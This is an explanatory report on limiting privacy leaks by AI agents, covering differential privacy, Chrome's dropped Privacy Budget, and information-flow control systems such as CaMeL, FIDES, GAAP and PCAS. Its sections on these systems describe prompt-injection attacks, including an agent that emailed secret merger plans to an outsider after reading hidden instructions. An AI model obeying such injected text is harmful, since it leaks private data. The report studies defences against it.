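Dwork and Nissim point out that as databases grow, it becomes realistic to limit the number of questions to well below the number of records. A national health survey can answer many questions with modest noise, but a clinic with 200 patients can't.

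### What no useful release can prevent

In 2006 Cynthia Dwork showed that no useful database can guarantee that its answers won't help anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't have learned otherwise. Some readers know things that the database's owner doesn't, and they can combine that knowledge with the answers.

In Dwork's example, a reader knows that a certain woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, so a published table of average heights reveals her exact height. This happens whether or not her record is in the data. A release is useful only if readers learn something from it, and there is always some outside fact that, combined with what they learn, would reveal something private about somebody.

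Dwork therefore proposed a different goal, that a reader should learn hardly anything more about a person than if that person's record had been left out. Some inferences would still be possible. For example, PRIVA-SEE inferred a participant's religion from their location, and religious statistics that met Dwork's goal would still support that conclusion.

### Differential privacy

The formal version of this goal is *differential privacy*. Let M be a program that takes a database and produces a noisy answer. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible answers,

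P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is. When ε is zero, the answer doesn't depend on anyone's record, so it is useless. When ε is 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so including one person's record can make any particular answer at most 1.65 times as likely.

The guarantee holds whatever the reader already knows and however powerful the reader's software is. Under its *composition rule*, the total epsilon for several releases is never more than the sum of their separate epsilons, though tighter limits exist for long series of releases. An organisation can therefore choose a total, subtract each release's epsilon from it and stop when nothing is left.

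In *local* differential privacy, a person's own device adds the noise before sending anything, so nobody else holds the exact data. For a yes-or-no question, the device can give the true answer about 62% of the time and the false one otherwise. A "yes" is then about 1.65 times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, which makes ε equal to 0.5.

With Bayes' rule, the composition rule turns into a limit on what a reader can conclude about a trait that 5% of people have:

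| Releases at ε = 0.5 | Total ε | Odds multiply by at most | Highest possible estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 13% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 39% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 148 | 89% |

After five releases, the odds that a person has the condition can rise from 1:19 to about 12:19, a probability of 39%, but only if all five answers are "yes". In the fictitious town, about 37 of the 400 people with the condition and 58 of the 7,600 without it would get five "yes" answers, and 37 out of 95 is 39%. The estimate would be lower for everyone else.

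The cap works only if somebody counts every release. If two companies each keep to a total of 2.5 and then pool what they have, the total is 5 and the highest possible estimate rises to 89%.

### Statistics and personal assistants

Noise like this suits statistics because it averages out over many people. If all 8,000 residents of the town answered once at ε = 0.5, the health department could correct for the known rate of false answers and estimate how common the condition is. The typical error would be about 2.2 percentage points, which is large when the true figure is 5%. With 8 million people, it would be 0.07 points.

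An assistant that reads one person's calendar can't average out the noise over many people. If it asked whether Thursday at four was free, the answer would be wrong 38% of the time. Making the answer right 99% of the time would require an ε of about 4.6. In the worst case, where the answer depends directly on the sensitive trait, a single release at that ε can raise an estimate of the trait's probability from 5% to 84%, as much as the calendar and photo signals did together in the earlier example.

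The usual practice is to fix the privacy budget and accept whatever accuracy it allows. *Agents That Know Too Much* describes a newer approach in which someone states how accurate an answer must be and the system gives up as little privacy as possible to reach that accuracy. This suits important decisions better, but a calendar entry usually has to be exactly right, so even the minimum privacy loss is large.

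Differential privacy is more promising when an agent works with many people's records. The survey describes systems that count the passages an agent retrieves from a private collection against a privacy budget. Others use differential privacy to create a synthetic collection, which an agent can then query any number of times. A hospital could use either approach to let an agent summarise trends across its patients' notes, but not to look up one patient's medication.

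A privacy budget can also be set too high to give much protection. Google built a service that gave advertisers noisy statistics about their ads. Its *Privacy Sandbox Progress Report* (2024) put the service's budget, ε, at up to 64 during testing. At 64, the formal limit allows the odds that a guess about someone is correct to multiply by more than 10²⁷, so any protection would have to come from other features of the system. Developers were still running out of budget, and some asked for a higher ε.

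### Chrome's Privacy Budget

Websites can fingerprint a browser by combining details such as its screen size, language and fonts, much as apps can fingerprint a phone by its sensors. Unlike a cookie, a fingerprint leaves nothing on the device for the user to delete.

Engineers measure identifying information in bits. A detail shared by half of all users provides one bit, and a detail shared by one user in 1,024 provides ten. If details are independent, their bits add up. *Technical Comments on Privacy Budget* (Rescorla, 2021) cites common estimates of 18 to 20 bits for a browser's whole fingerprint. In a sample of more than 2 million users, 33.6% had a unique fingerprint.

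Google's Privacy Budget proposal would have capped the number of bits each site could collect. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, described the proposal as its "overarching strategy" against fingerprinting. According to the project's outline, *Privacy Budget*, Chrome would first have used data from browsers in everyday use to estimate how much each interface reveals. It would then have kept a running total for each site until the user cleared that site's data.

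Once a site went over the limit, the browser could have answered further requests with an error, a vague answer or a generic one. Or it could have cut off the page's storage and network requests, so that the page could read more but not send out what it read.

Browsers also send some details, such as the preferred language, whether or not a site asks for them, so Chrome would have had to count all of these as read. The developers expected that 3D games and video calls might never fit within a reasonable budget, so those sites would have shown the user a permission prompt instead.

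The proposal addressed the weakness of permissions that cover one source at a time. It would have let a site read the screen size or the list of fonts, but not every revealing detail at once.

### Mozilla's objections

In 2021 Mozilla, which makes the rival browser Firefox, published a detailed critique by Rescorla. Much of it is about how hard it is to measure what a site has learned. Finding out that someone uses Chrome reveals very little, because so many people do, but finding out that they use the rare Tor browser reveals a lot. If the budget counted the average amount revealed by that detail against every site, it would overcount in most cases and greatly undercount in a few. Counting the actual amount would require every browser to hold an up-to-date table of how common each value is.

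Details also overlap, so adding up their bits can give too high a total. Suppose one user in 16 has a screen of a certain width, and only those users have a certain screen height. Each measurement reveals four bits, but a site that reads both still learns only four. The photo in the fictitious town that duplicates a calendar entry presents the same problem. Addition can also give too low a total for a particular person, if that person has two common values that rarely occur together. A correct calculation would need the frequency of every combination of values. Rescorla considered this impractical, partly because the table would be enormous and partly because the browser's maker would have to fingerprint its own users to compile it.

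The cap would have been hard to set. With about 4 billion internet users, a cap of 24 bits would leave each person in a group of about 256 if fingerprints were spread evenly. They aren't, so some groups would be much smaller and the cap would need to be lower. Yet five values that Firefox sends with an ordinary page request already come to about 11 bits when simply added together. The fingerprint figures also leave out the user's internet address, which is often enough to identify someone by itself.

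Many sites would probably have exceeded any sensible limit in normal use. About 65% of pages loaded in Chrome read the screen's width, often just to fit the page to it. Any code a page loaded from other companies, such as advertisers, would have drawn on the same budget. If an advertiser's code loaded first, it could use up the budget, and a video call on the same page might fail. With a faster connection to a different server, the call might work. Mozilla's *Analysis of Google's Privacy Budget Proposal* warned that some users would see failures that others never did.

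One objection was that sites could have used the budget itself to track visitors. A site could have used up its budget with a different pattern of requests for each visitor, then recognised the visitor later by which requests still worked. Returning a generic value instead of an error would not have fully hidden the pattern, because any non-generic answer would have shown that the site was still within budget when it first made that request.

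Mozilla recommended exposing less information in each new web feature, gradually reducing what existing features reveal, and blocking sites that show a pattern of abuse. Brave, whose browser uses the same underlying code as Chrome, was also sceptical of budgets that change as a site uses them.

### What became of the proposal

Google's *Privacy Budget*, a page for web developers, said that Chrome would not enforce a budget before 2024 and that no browser had implemented one. In January 2024 the UK's competition regulator, the CMA, reported that Google was no longer actively considering the idea. The CMA was monitoring Google's legal commitments about Privacy Sandbox, the wider programme that included Privacy Budget. Google's own report for the same period notes only that nobody had given feedback on Privacy Budget that quarter. It is therefore unclear how much Mozilla's objections influenced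 the decision.

The rest of the programme also shrank. Google had planned to remove third-party cookies, which advertisers use to follow people between sites, and a fingerprinting limit would have stopped those advertisers from switching to fingerprinting instead. But in July 2024 Google announced that it would keep the cookies. Clifford Chance's *The cookie doesn't crumble after all* (2025) reports that the regulator released Google from its commitments in October 2025. Google retired several other Privacy Sandbox tools at about the same time. The privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik notes that Google had also relaxed its protections against fingerprinting in February 2025.

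Google's decision to keep the cookies took away one of the main reasons for a budget, but it can't explain why Google dropped the idea, which happened at least six months earlier.

### The Battery Status interface

Browser makers have had more success with single interfaces. The Battery Status interface let a web page read a device's charge level and the estimated time until the battery was full or empty, without asking the user. A page could use this to save power when the battery was low.

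In 2015 Olejnik and three colleagues showed that battery readings could also identify a device for a short time. Two sites that received the same charge level and remaining time at the same moment probably had the same visitor. Firefox on Linux made this easier by reporting the charge level to many decimal places.

Mozilla first rounded the battery charge level, then removed web pages' access to the Battery Status API in 2017. Chrome kept the API but later restricted it to encrypted pages.

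Neither change required anyone to estimate bits, measure overlaps or keep a running total for each site. The changes also caused fairly little disruption, because few sites depended on the feature. In 2021, about 10% of pages loaded in Chrome read the battery status, compared with 65% that read the screen's width.

An agent needs most of what it reads, just as a web page needs the screen's width. An agent that arranges meetings needs the calendar, for example. But the calendar tool could return only the free hours, without names or places, which would be similar to rounding the screen's width.

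### What carries over to agents

Permission systems for agents don't keep a running total of disclosure. *Agents That Know Too Much* describes budgeting disclosure across a whole session as an open problem, and experience with capping it in databases and browsers helps explain why.

A disclosure budget needs a unit, and browser makers could at least try to count bits, because a screen has one of a limited number of widths and can be compared with millions of other users' screens. A calendar entry such as "Dr Patel, 4 pm, bring the scan" has no such list of possible values. A language model could estimate how unusual the sentence is, but that is a poor measure of how sensitive it is. Learning that a resident of the fictitious town has the private condition reveals about 4 bits, while a random eight-digit booking reference reveals about 27. A budget of 20 bits would therefore block the booking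 reference and let the diagnosis through.

Someone could instead decide by hand how much each kind of information counts toward the cap, with health counting a lot and restaurant preferences a little. This would bring back the problem of overlap in a harder form. A request for a quiet table near a cancer clinic would look like a restaurant preference, and how much it counts should depend on what the recipient already knows.

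The sources also have to stay fixed long enough for somebody to measure them. The tracker research assumed a database that didn't change during an attack, and Chrome's developers could list the interfaces in their own browser. An agent may find a new tool halfway through a task, and a web search can bring in pages that nobody considered when setting the budget. Dwork's argument applies especially to agents, because they may be able to find the outside knowledge that turns a harmless fact into a private one by searching for it.

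An agent that ran out of budget would fail in the way Mozilla predicted. It might read a long email thread early in a task and then be unable to send the hotel a guest's name, even though the booking would have gone through if it had worked in a different order. If an agent refused to answer only when a question came close to a sensitive subject, its refusals could also reveal information, as refusals did in the experiments by Kaneko and colleagues.

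A budget based on measurement also becomes less reliable as models improve. If a company set its limit by testing today's models on a typical inbox, the limit would probably be too loose for next year's models, and the company couldn't take back what it had already released. Differential privacy's limits don't weaken in this way, because they hold for any reader, including future models. But they apply only to data with added noise, and an agent usually has to read a person's calendar exactly as it is.

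## Tracking information flow inside agents and sandboxes

*Information-flow control* limits where information may go, whereas a disclosure budget limits how much a reader receives. The system attaches labels to data, carries them to everything an agent derives from that data, and checks them before the agent sends anything out. *Agents That Know Too Much* recommends information-flow control to developers who can adopt only one advanced protection. Several research groups built versions for agents in 2025 and 2026.

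### What a sandbox leaves alone

An ordinary sandbox limits which files, devices, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. Tallam describes a healthcare deployment in which nine agents ran under such limits for 90 days. They were isolated, could connect only to approved addresses, and relied on a separate program to hold their passwords.

None of this restricts what an agent concludes from data already inside the sandbox. An agent allowed to read a calendar, search the web and send email can work out that its user is ill and email that conclusion to an approved address without breaking a rule. Blocking email would stop the disclosure, but the agent could no longer arrange meetings.

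A sandbox can be combined with labels. *ActPlane* (2026) tracks these labels in the operating system, so its rules also apply when an agent acts indirectly, for example through a script.

### How labels follow data

The system first gives every source a label. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe labels that list the people allowed to read the data. When the agent derives something from several sources, the result gets the strictest combination of their labels. With lists of readers, that leaves only the people who appear on every list:

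readers(result) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2)

Before the agent sends the result, a check stops the message if any recipient is missing from the label's list. The check is ordinary software outside the model, so text that misleads the model does not affect the check.

Suppose Maya asks her agent to tell her employer that she will miss Thursday's meeting. Her private calendar has the entry "4 pm, Northfield Clinic". The agent looks up the clinic's public web page to work out the travel time and learns that the clinic treats only infertility. It then drafts a message: "Maya can't attend on Thursday because she has a fertility appointment."

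| Item | Who may read it |
| --- | --- |
| Calendar entry | Maya |
| Clinic's web page | Everyone |
| Draft message | Maya, the only reader on both lists |

The employer isn't on the draft's list, so the system blocks the message.

Neither source states that Maya is having fertility treatment, so a filter that looked for text copied from the calendar would miss this conclusion. The label covers it without anyone having to predict the inference, because the label depends on the draft's sources, not its wording.

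The same rule also blocks "Maya is busy on Thursday at four", which is all she wanted to send, because that sentence comes from the calendar too.

Many systems also use *integrity* labels, which record whether data came from a trusted source. If the clinic's page contained hidden instructions to forward Maya's inbox, the system would detect that untrusted text had influenced the agent and block the email. Most tests of information-flow control for agents cover this attack, called prompt injection, rather than inference.

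### Four systems compared

Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES date from 2025, and GAAP and PCAS from 2026.

| System | What it tracks | Where it enforces its rules | How long the tracking lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL | Values in a program that a model writes in advance | In the software that runs the program | One program |
| FIDES | Permitted readers and trustworthiness of messages and tool results | Before each tool call | One task |
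| GAAP | Named items of private data, and who has received them | In the software that runs the agent's plan | From one task to the next |
| PCAS | The earlier messages, calls and results that an action depends on | Before each action | One session, across several agents |

In CaMeL, a model that has seen only the user's request writes a complete program for the task. Nothing in a later email or web page can change the program, but the model can't adapt it either. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed fewer tasks than the paper's own system, GAAP, on AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 agent tasks. The paper also cites a 0% result for CaMeL on AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks that often require an agent to change course.

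FIDES lets the model plan as it goes. If reading a tool's result would put a stricter label on the conversation, FIDES stores the result in a variable, which the model can pass to another tool without seeing the contents. When the model needs information from the contents, a second model with no tools reads them and answers in a restricted format.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. Costa and colleagues report that when both agents had to obey the policies, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the policy checks switched off, FIDES did 6.3% worse than the basic agent. The gains therefore presumably arise because the basic agent completes fewer tasks when it has to obey the policies.

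GAAP stores private items, such as a passport number, on the user's side and uses each item's name as its label. The model writes a plan that refers to items by name, and GAAP fills in the values when it runs the plan. Before an item goes to a new recipient, GAAP prompts the user for permission and saves the answer for that item and recipient.

GAAP also logs every disclosure. In the paper's example, an agent gives an airline the user's passport number to check in for a flight. In a later, separate task, the user asks the agent to email the airline's confirmation to a friend. Because the log records that the airline has the passport number, GAAP treats the confirmation as possibly containing that number and asks the user about it before sending the email.

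Stanley and colleagues tried seven injection attacks on 20 tasks. All seven worked on at least some tasks against an unprotected agent. Five worked on at least some tasks against each of two defences that rely on a model's judgement, and none worked against GAAP.

GAAP completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than the unprotected agent. It did about as well on AgentDojo and 10% worse on AgentDyn. Both of those tests assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so the results don't reflect tasks that a cautious user would have stopped. Some failures came from planning too early. In one, the plan prohibited retrying a purchase, but the shop then required a one-time code and a second attempt.

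GAAP is also slow and expensive. It took 188 seconds per task on the two larger sets, compared with 28 for the unprotected agent, and cost 2.9 times as much. In a separate run of 100 tasks, it asked the user an average of 1.5 questions per task, compared with 3.8 when it couldn't reuse earlier answers.

### The rise from 48% to 93%

*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes PCAS, which works with existing agents. PCAS records which earlier events each action depends on, including events in other agents, and checks the action against written rules before it happens. The paper reports that PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% in customer service tasks.

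Few of the rules behind those figures concern privacy. One forbids an airline's agent from adding baggage the customer didn't request, and another requires a shop's agent to use the original payment method when it changes an order. The 48% also isn't typical of customer service, because the researchers chose six tasks designed to provoke violations. Three models attempted each task five times with PCAS and five times without it.

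PCAS stops forbidden actions before they happen, and the paper reports no violations in the protected runs. The remaining 7% of runs presumably failed for some other reason.

In a later version of the work, which renamed the system FORGE, the researchers ran the agents on all 164 airline and retail tasks. The success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. A block can help an agent finish a task correctly, because it comes with an explanation and the agent can try something else.

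In a smaller experiment that bears more directly on information flow, an agent using GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise a document containing hidden instructions to email secret merger plans to an outsider. When its only safeguard was a prompt telling it not to leak data, it sent the plans in all five trials. Under each of three sets of PCAS rules, it never sent them, and it still completed a legitimate email task every time.

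One of those sets blocks an email only if the recipient is outside the organisation, untrusted text has influenced the agent, and the agent has read sensitive data. This works well against hidden instructions but would do little about ordinary oversharing. If Maya's agent ran on her employer's systems, her manager would count as an internal recipient and the fertility message would go out. An agent that had read only her calendar, and no untrusted text, could email the calendar's contents to anyone.

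### Testing the survey's claim

*Agents That Know Too Much* maps nine kinds of protection against six kinds of leak. It concludes that only information-flow control covers both compositional leakage, which comes from combining several releases, and inference that builds up over time. The abstract describes this inference as "cross-session", but the conclusion makes the weaker claim that it happens "across a session". Among the four systems, only GAAP was built to track information from one task to the next.

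The claim holds best when an agent combines private sources into a single message. Like Maya's draft, the message inherits the strictest label among its sources, however many there are. If several agents share the work, PCAS can trace the message back through all of them.

It holds less well when each source looks harmless on its own. In the earlier experiment with the customer named John, each agent's table could reasonably carry a permissive label. Combining permissive labels gives another permissive label, even if the combined tables reveal a heart condition. PCAS could enforce a rule against using the name and purchase tables in one answer, but someone would have to anticipate the combination and write the rule.

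The claim is weakest when the recipient combines the data. Suppose a company in the fictitious town asks for the calendar signal in March and the photo signal in June. GAAP would prompt the user separately for each request. If the user approved both, GAAP would store two approvals, and the company's estimate for someone who shows both signals would reach 84%. GAAP's log would contain both disclosures, but GAAP uses the log to label data that comes back from a recipient, not to assess what the recipient can infer.

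That log could be the starting point for a limit on aggregation. Surapani and colleagues, whose review cites GAAP, found that existing systems lack such a limit.

The published tests mostly measure whether an attacker can make an agent send specific stored data, so they don't settle whether information-flow tracking systems prevent leaks through inference. A better test would run these systems on something like the tool-orchestration benchmark, where the leak is a conclusion that no single source contains.

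### Sources with the wrong label

Information-flow control depends on labels that somebody chose before the agent started. A phone that lets any app read its motion sensors would probably label the readings as harmless, and speech recovered from them would inherit that label. The person choosing a label has to know what the source can reveal, which is also the difficulty with permission systems.

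Even correct labels can fail to protect someone. Anthropic's interviews with scientists were public, and so were the papers that an agent used to identify some of the interviewees. A system that gives a result the strictest label among its sources would therefore label the names public and let the agent send them to anyone. A model may also recognise a person from its training, and that knowledge has no label.

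Maya's calendar could cause a similar problem even if she makes no mistake. If she shares it with her manager to schedule meetings, the manager is on its list of readers. The draft about fertility treatment then passes the check, although she meant to share only an appointment.

### Actions that reveal a fact

An agent can also disclose information by acting on it. Suppose Maya's agent follows the plan "if there is a clinic visit on Thursday, ask to move the meeting". The request may contain nothing from the calendar, but the agent sends it only if there is a visit, so anyone who knows the plan and sees the request can infer that Maya has a clinic visit on Thursday.

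GAAP covers this case. When a plan branches on private data, GAAP puts that data's label on every step until the branches rejoin, including steps that don't use the data directly. It would therefore ask Maya before sending the request. If she refused, the plan would continue, and the refusal would carry the label too, so the agent's later calls couldn't reveal that she had refused.

FIDES gives less protection here. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the sequence of an agent's tool calls can still leak information.

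GAAP still leaves some private information exposed. It treats the user's request as public, so someone who types "find me a fertility clinic" reveals that interest to the company that runs the model. It doesn't hide the timing or order of requests. The names of stored items are also public, and a name like "insulin prescription" reveals a good deal even without the item's value. The user can reject a revealing name, but has to notice it first.

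### Labels that spread too far

A model usually reads everything into one conversation, and nobody can say exactly which parts influenced a given sentence, so it is safest to assume that all of them did. Once Maya's agent has read her calendar, everything it writes afterwards carries the calendar's label, even a request for the weather. After reading a few private sources, the agent may be allowed to message hardly anyone.

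Palumbo and colleagues measured how costly this caution can be. They rebuilt FIDES's policy in FORGE and compared it on AgentDojo with their own policy, which also tracks where information came from. In every case the agent's prompt repeated the user's request, a simple defence against injected instructions:

| Protection | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed during an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
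| Prompt alone | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Prompt and FORGE's policy | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Prompt and FIDES's policy | 33.2% | 34.4% |

FORGE's policy cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also stopped the agent from completing about a quarter of the tasks it otherwise could. FIDES's policy stopped it from completing well over half. FORGE doesn't change how an agent plans, so its version of FIDES probably lacked the variables that FIDES uses to keep labels from spreading. The 33.2% figure is therefore better evidence about strict labels in an ordinary agent than about FIDES as Microsoft built it.

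Other tests found smaller losses in task completion. In GAAP's own 20 tasks, where the researchers did enforce specific permissions, none failed because labels had spread too far. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that puts fixed labels on agents and tools and restricts the paths between them. The system blocked all the attacks in its tests and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. The loss evidently depends a lot on the policy and the tasks, so a single percentage is weak evidence about information-flow control in general.

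A less cautious system could estimate the probability that private data influenced a message. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) starts with probabilities for basic facts, such as whether a source is sensitive, and uses them to calculate how likely an outgoing message is to be sensitive. This method could let the weather request through, but the result depends on the starting probabilities, which someone has to supply.

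### Approving a release

Every practical system needs a way to send out information derived from private data. This is usually called *declassification*, which means approving the release of information that its label would otherwise block. Maya's agent needs it to send "busy on Thursday at four".

One method is to restrict the form of the answer. FIDES can require its second model to answer yes or no, or to choose from a list, and then apply a looser label to the reply. A choice among *n* options reveals at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes or no reveals at most one bit, whereas free text could contain the whole calendar. But even a yes or no can be sensitive if the question is "Is Maya having fertility treatment?"

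GAAP leaves the decision to the user. A typical question is whether to send the contents of a named file to a named address. This is more specific than a permission prompt because it includes the recipient and appears at the moment of sending. However, it identifies only the data, not what the recipient could learn from it. The test with short texts showed that people are poor at predicting this.

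An organisation can also write rules for releasing information. Palumbo and colleagues demonstrate this with a personal assistant split into separate agents for a man named Alex, his manager, his project team and a client. The manager's agent asks whether Alex is free that week. Alex's agent finds his medical appointments, a family dinner and a note about new medication. Its first reply mentions doctor's appointments and stress over a failed pitch, so the system rejects it and tells the agent to remove all reasons. The second reply gives only the times when Alex is unavailable and says that Friday afternoon is open.

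For the second attempt, the model receives its rejected reply and the reason for the rejection, but not the calendar or messages used to write that reply. It can remove details but cannot look up new ones.

The weak point is the check that found the reasons, which a language model carried out because no fixed rule can recognise every way of describing a medical appointment. If the model overlooks one, the details go to the manager. Another rule in the same demonstration lets a client see results from an unreleased product only if a vice-president has approved it. The system can enforce this rule exactly because it only has to look for a record of the approval, but the vice-president still has to decide what the client should learn.

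*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a dedicated program make more of these judgements. The program would consider who is asking, for what purpose and in what setting, then choose how much detail to release. In the paper's example, a senior manager who asks for a summary of a financial report gets specific figures and client information, while a junior analyst gets an overview without them. This fits how people share information better than a yes-or-no rule does. However, the paper has no test results, and part of the program would be a model that can misjudge the context.

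Repeating a harmless release can also reveal private information. If Maya's agent reports that she is busy at four every Thursday for three months, her manager may guess that she is having treatment. Each message contains only a time and would pass the check that Alex's second reply passed. The person or program approving the release would need to see the earlier messages to catch the pattern.

### Giving the agent less data

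Under data minimization, an agent receives only what its current task needs, which leaves less data to label or leak. In AirGapAgent, an early example designed by researchers at Google in 2024, a separate model selected the information relevant to a task before the agent communicated with outside parties. AgentDAM, a later benchmark, tests whether web agents follow the same principle.

The PCAS experiment with the merger plans shows the advantage. With clearance for top-secret files, the agent followed the hidden instructions to read the plans and try to email them to the outsider. It made nine attempts over five trials, and the system blocked them all. With a lower clearance, the agent never saw the plans. It still tried to send two emails outside, which the system also blocked, but they wouldn't have contained the plans even if they had gone through. The lower clearance was enough for the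 legitimate task, which the agent completed in all five trials.

The hard part is deciding which data a task needs. Whatever selects the data has to read all of it, so using a model for this gives a second model broad access, although that model can run without internet access or tools. The selection also has to happen before the agent starts working, so it can leave out data that turns out to matter. For example, an agent that receives only Thursday's calendar entries can't suggest moving the meeting to Friday.

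Minimization also can't remove clues that the task requires. Maya's agent needs the clinic's name to work out the travel time, and it can infer the clinic's specialty from that name. Labels are more useful here because they let the agent use the name while keeping the conclusion from her employer.

### Computing the answer locally

Another way to reduce what leaves a device is to do the calculation there and send only the result. GAAP partly works like this. Someone can ask whether they are old enough to vote without entering their date of birth. The model writes a plan that refers to the date by name, and software on the user's computer looks up the date.

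An exact date of birth provides nearly 15 bits of information, because an 80-year span contains about 29,000 possible dates, while whether someone is over 18 provides at most one bit. By default, GAAP gives a value derived from the date of birth the same label as the date itself, so its labels don't reflect this difference. Someone can write an exception for a particular tool, which is another form of declassification.

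Many tasks need more than a simple comparison. Understanding a long email, for example, requires a language model, which often runs on another company's servers. GAAP treats that company as an outside recipient and asks the user's permission to share data with it. These requests made up about half of GAAP's questions in the 100-task run. A model on the user's own device would avoid this disclosure, though it would probably be less capable. *Agents That Know Too Much* also describes special hardware that can process data on a remote server without revealing it to the server's owner.

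Both arrangements protect the data during the calculation, but neither limits what a recipient can learn from the answers. A service that asks whether someone was born before a certain date gets one bit of information. If it chooses each new date to halve the remaining possibilities, 15 questions are enough to find the exact date of birth.
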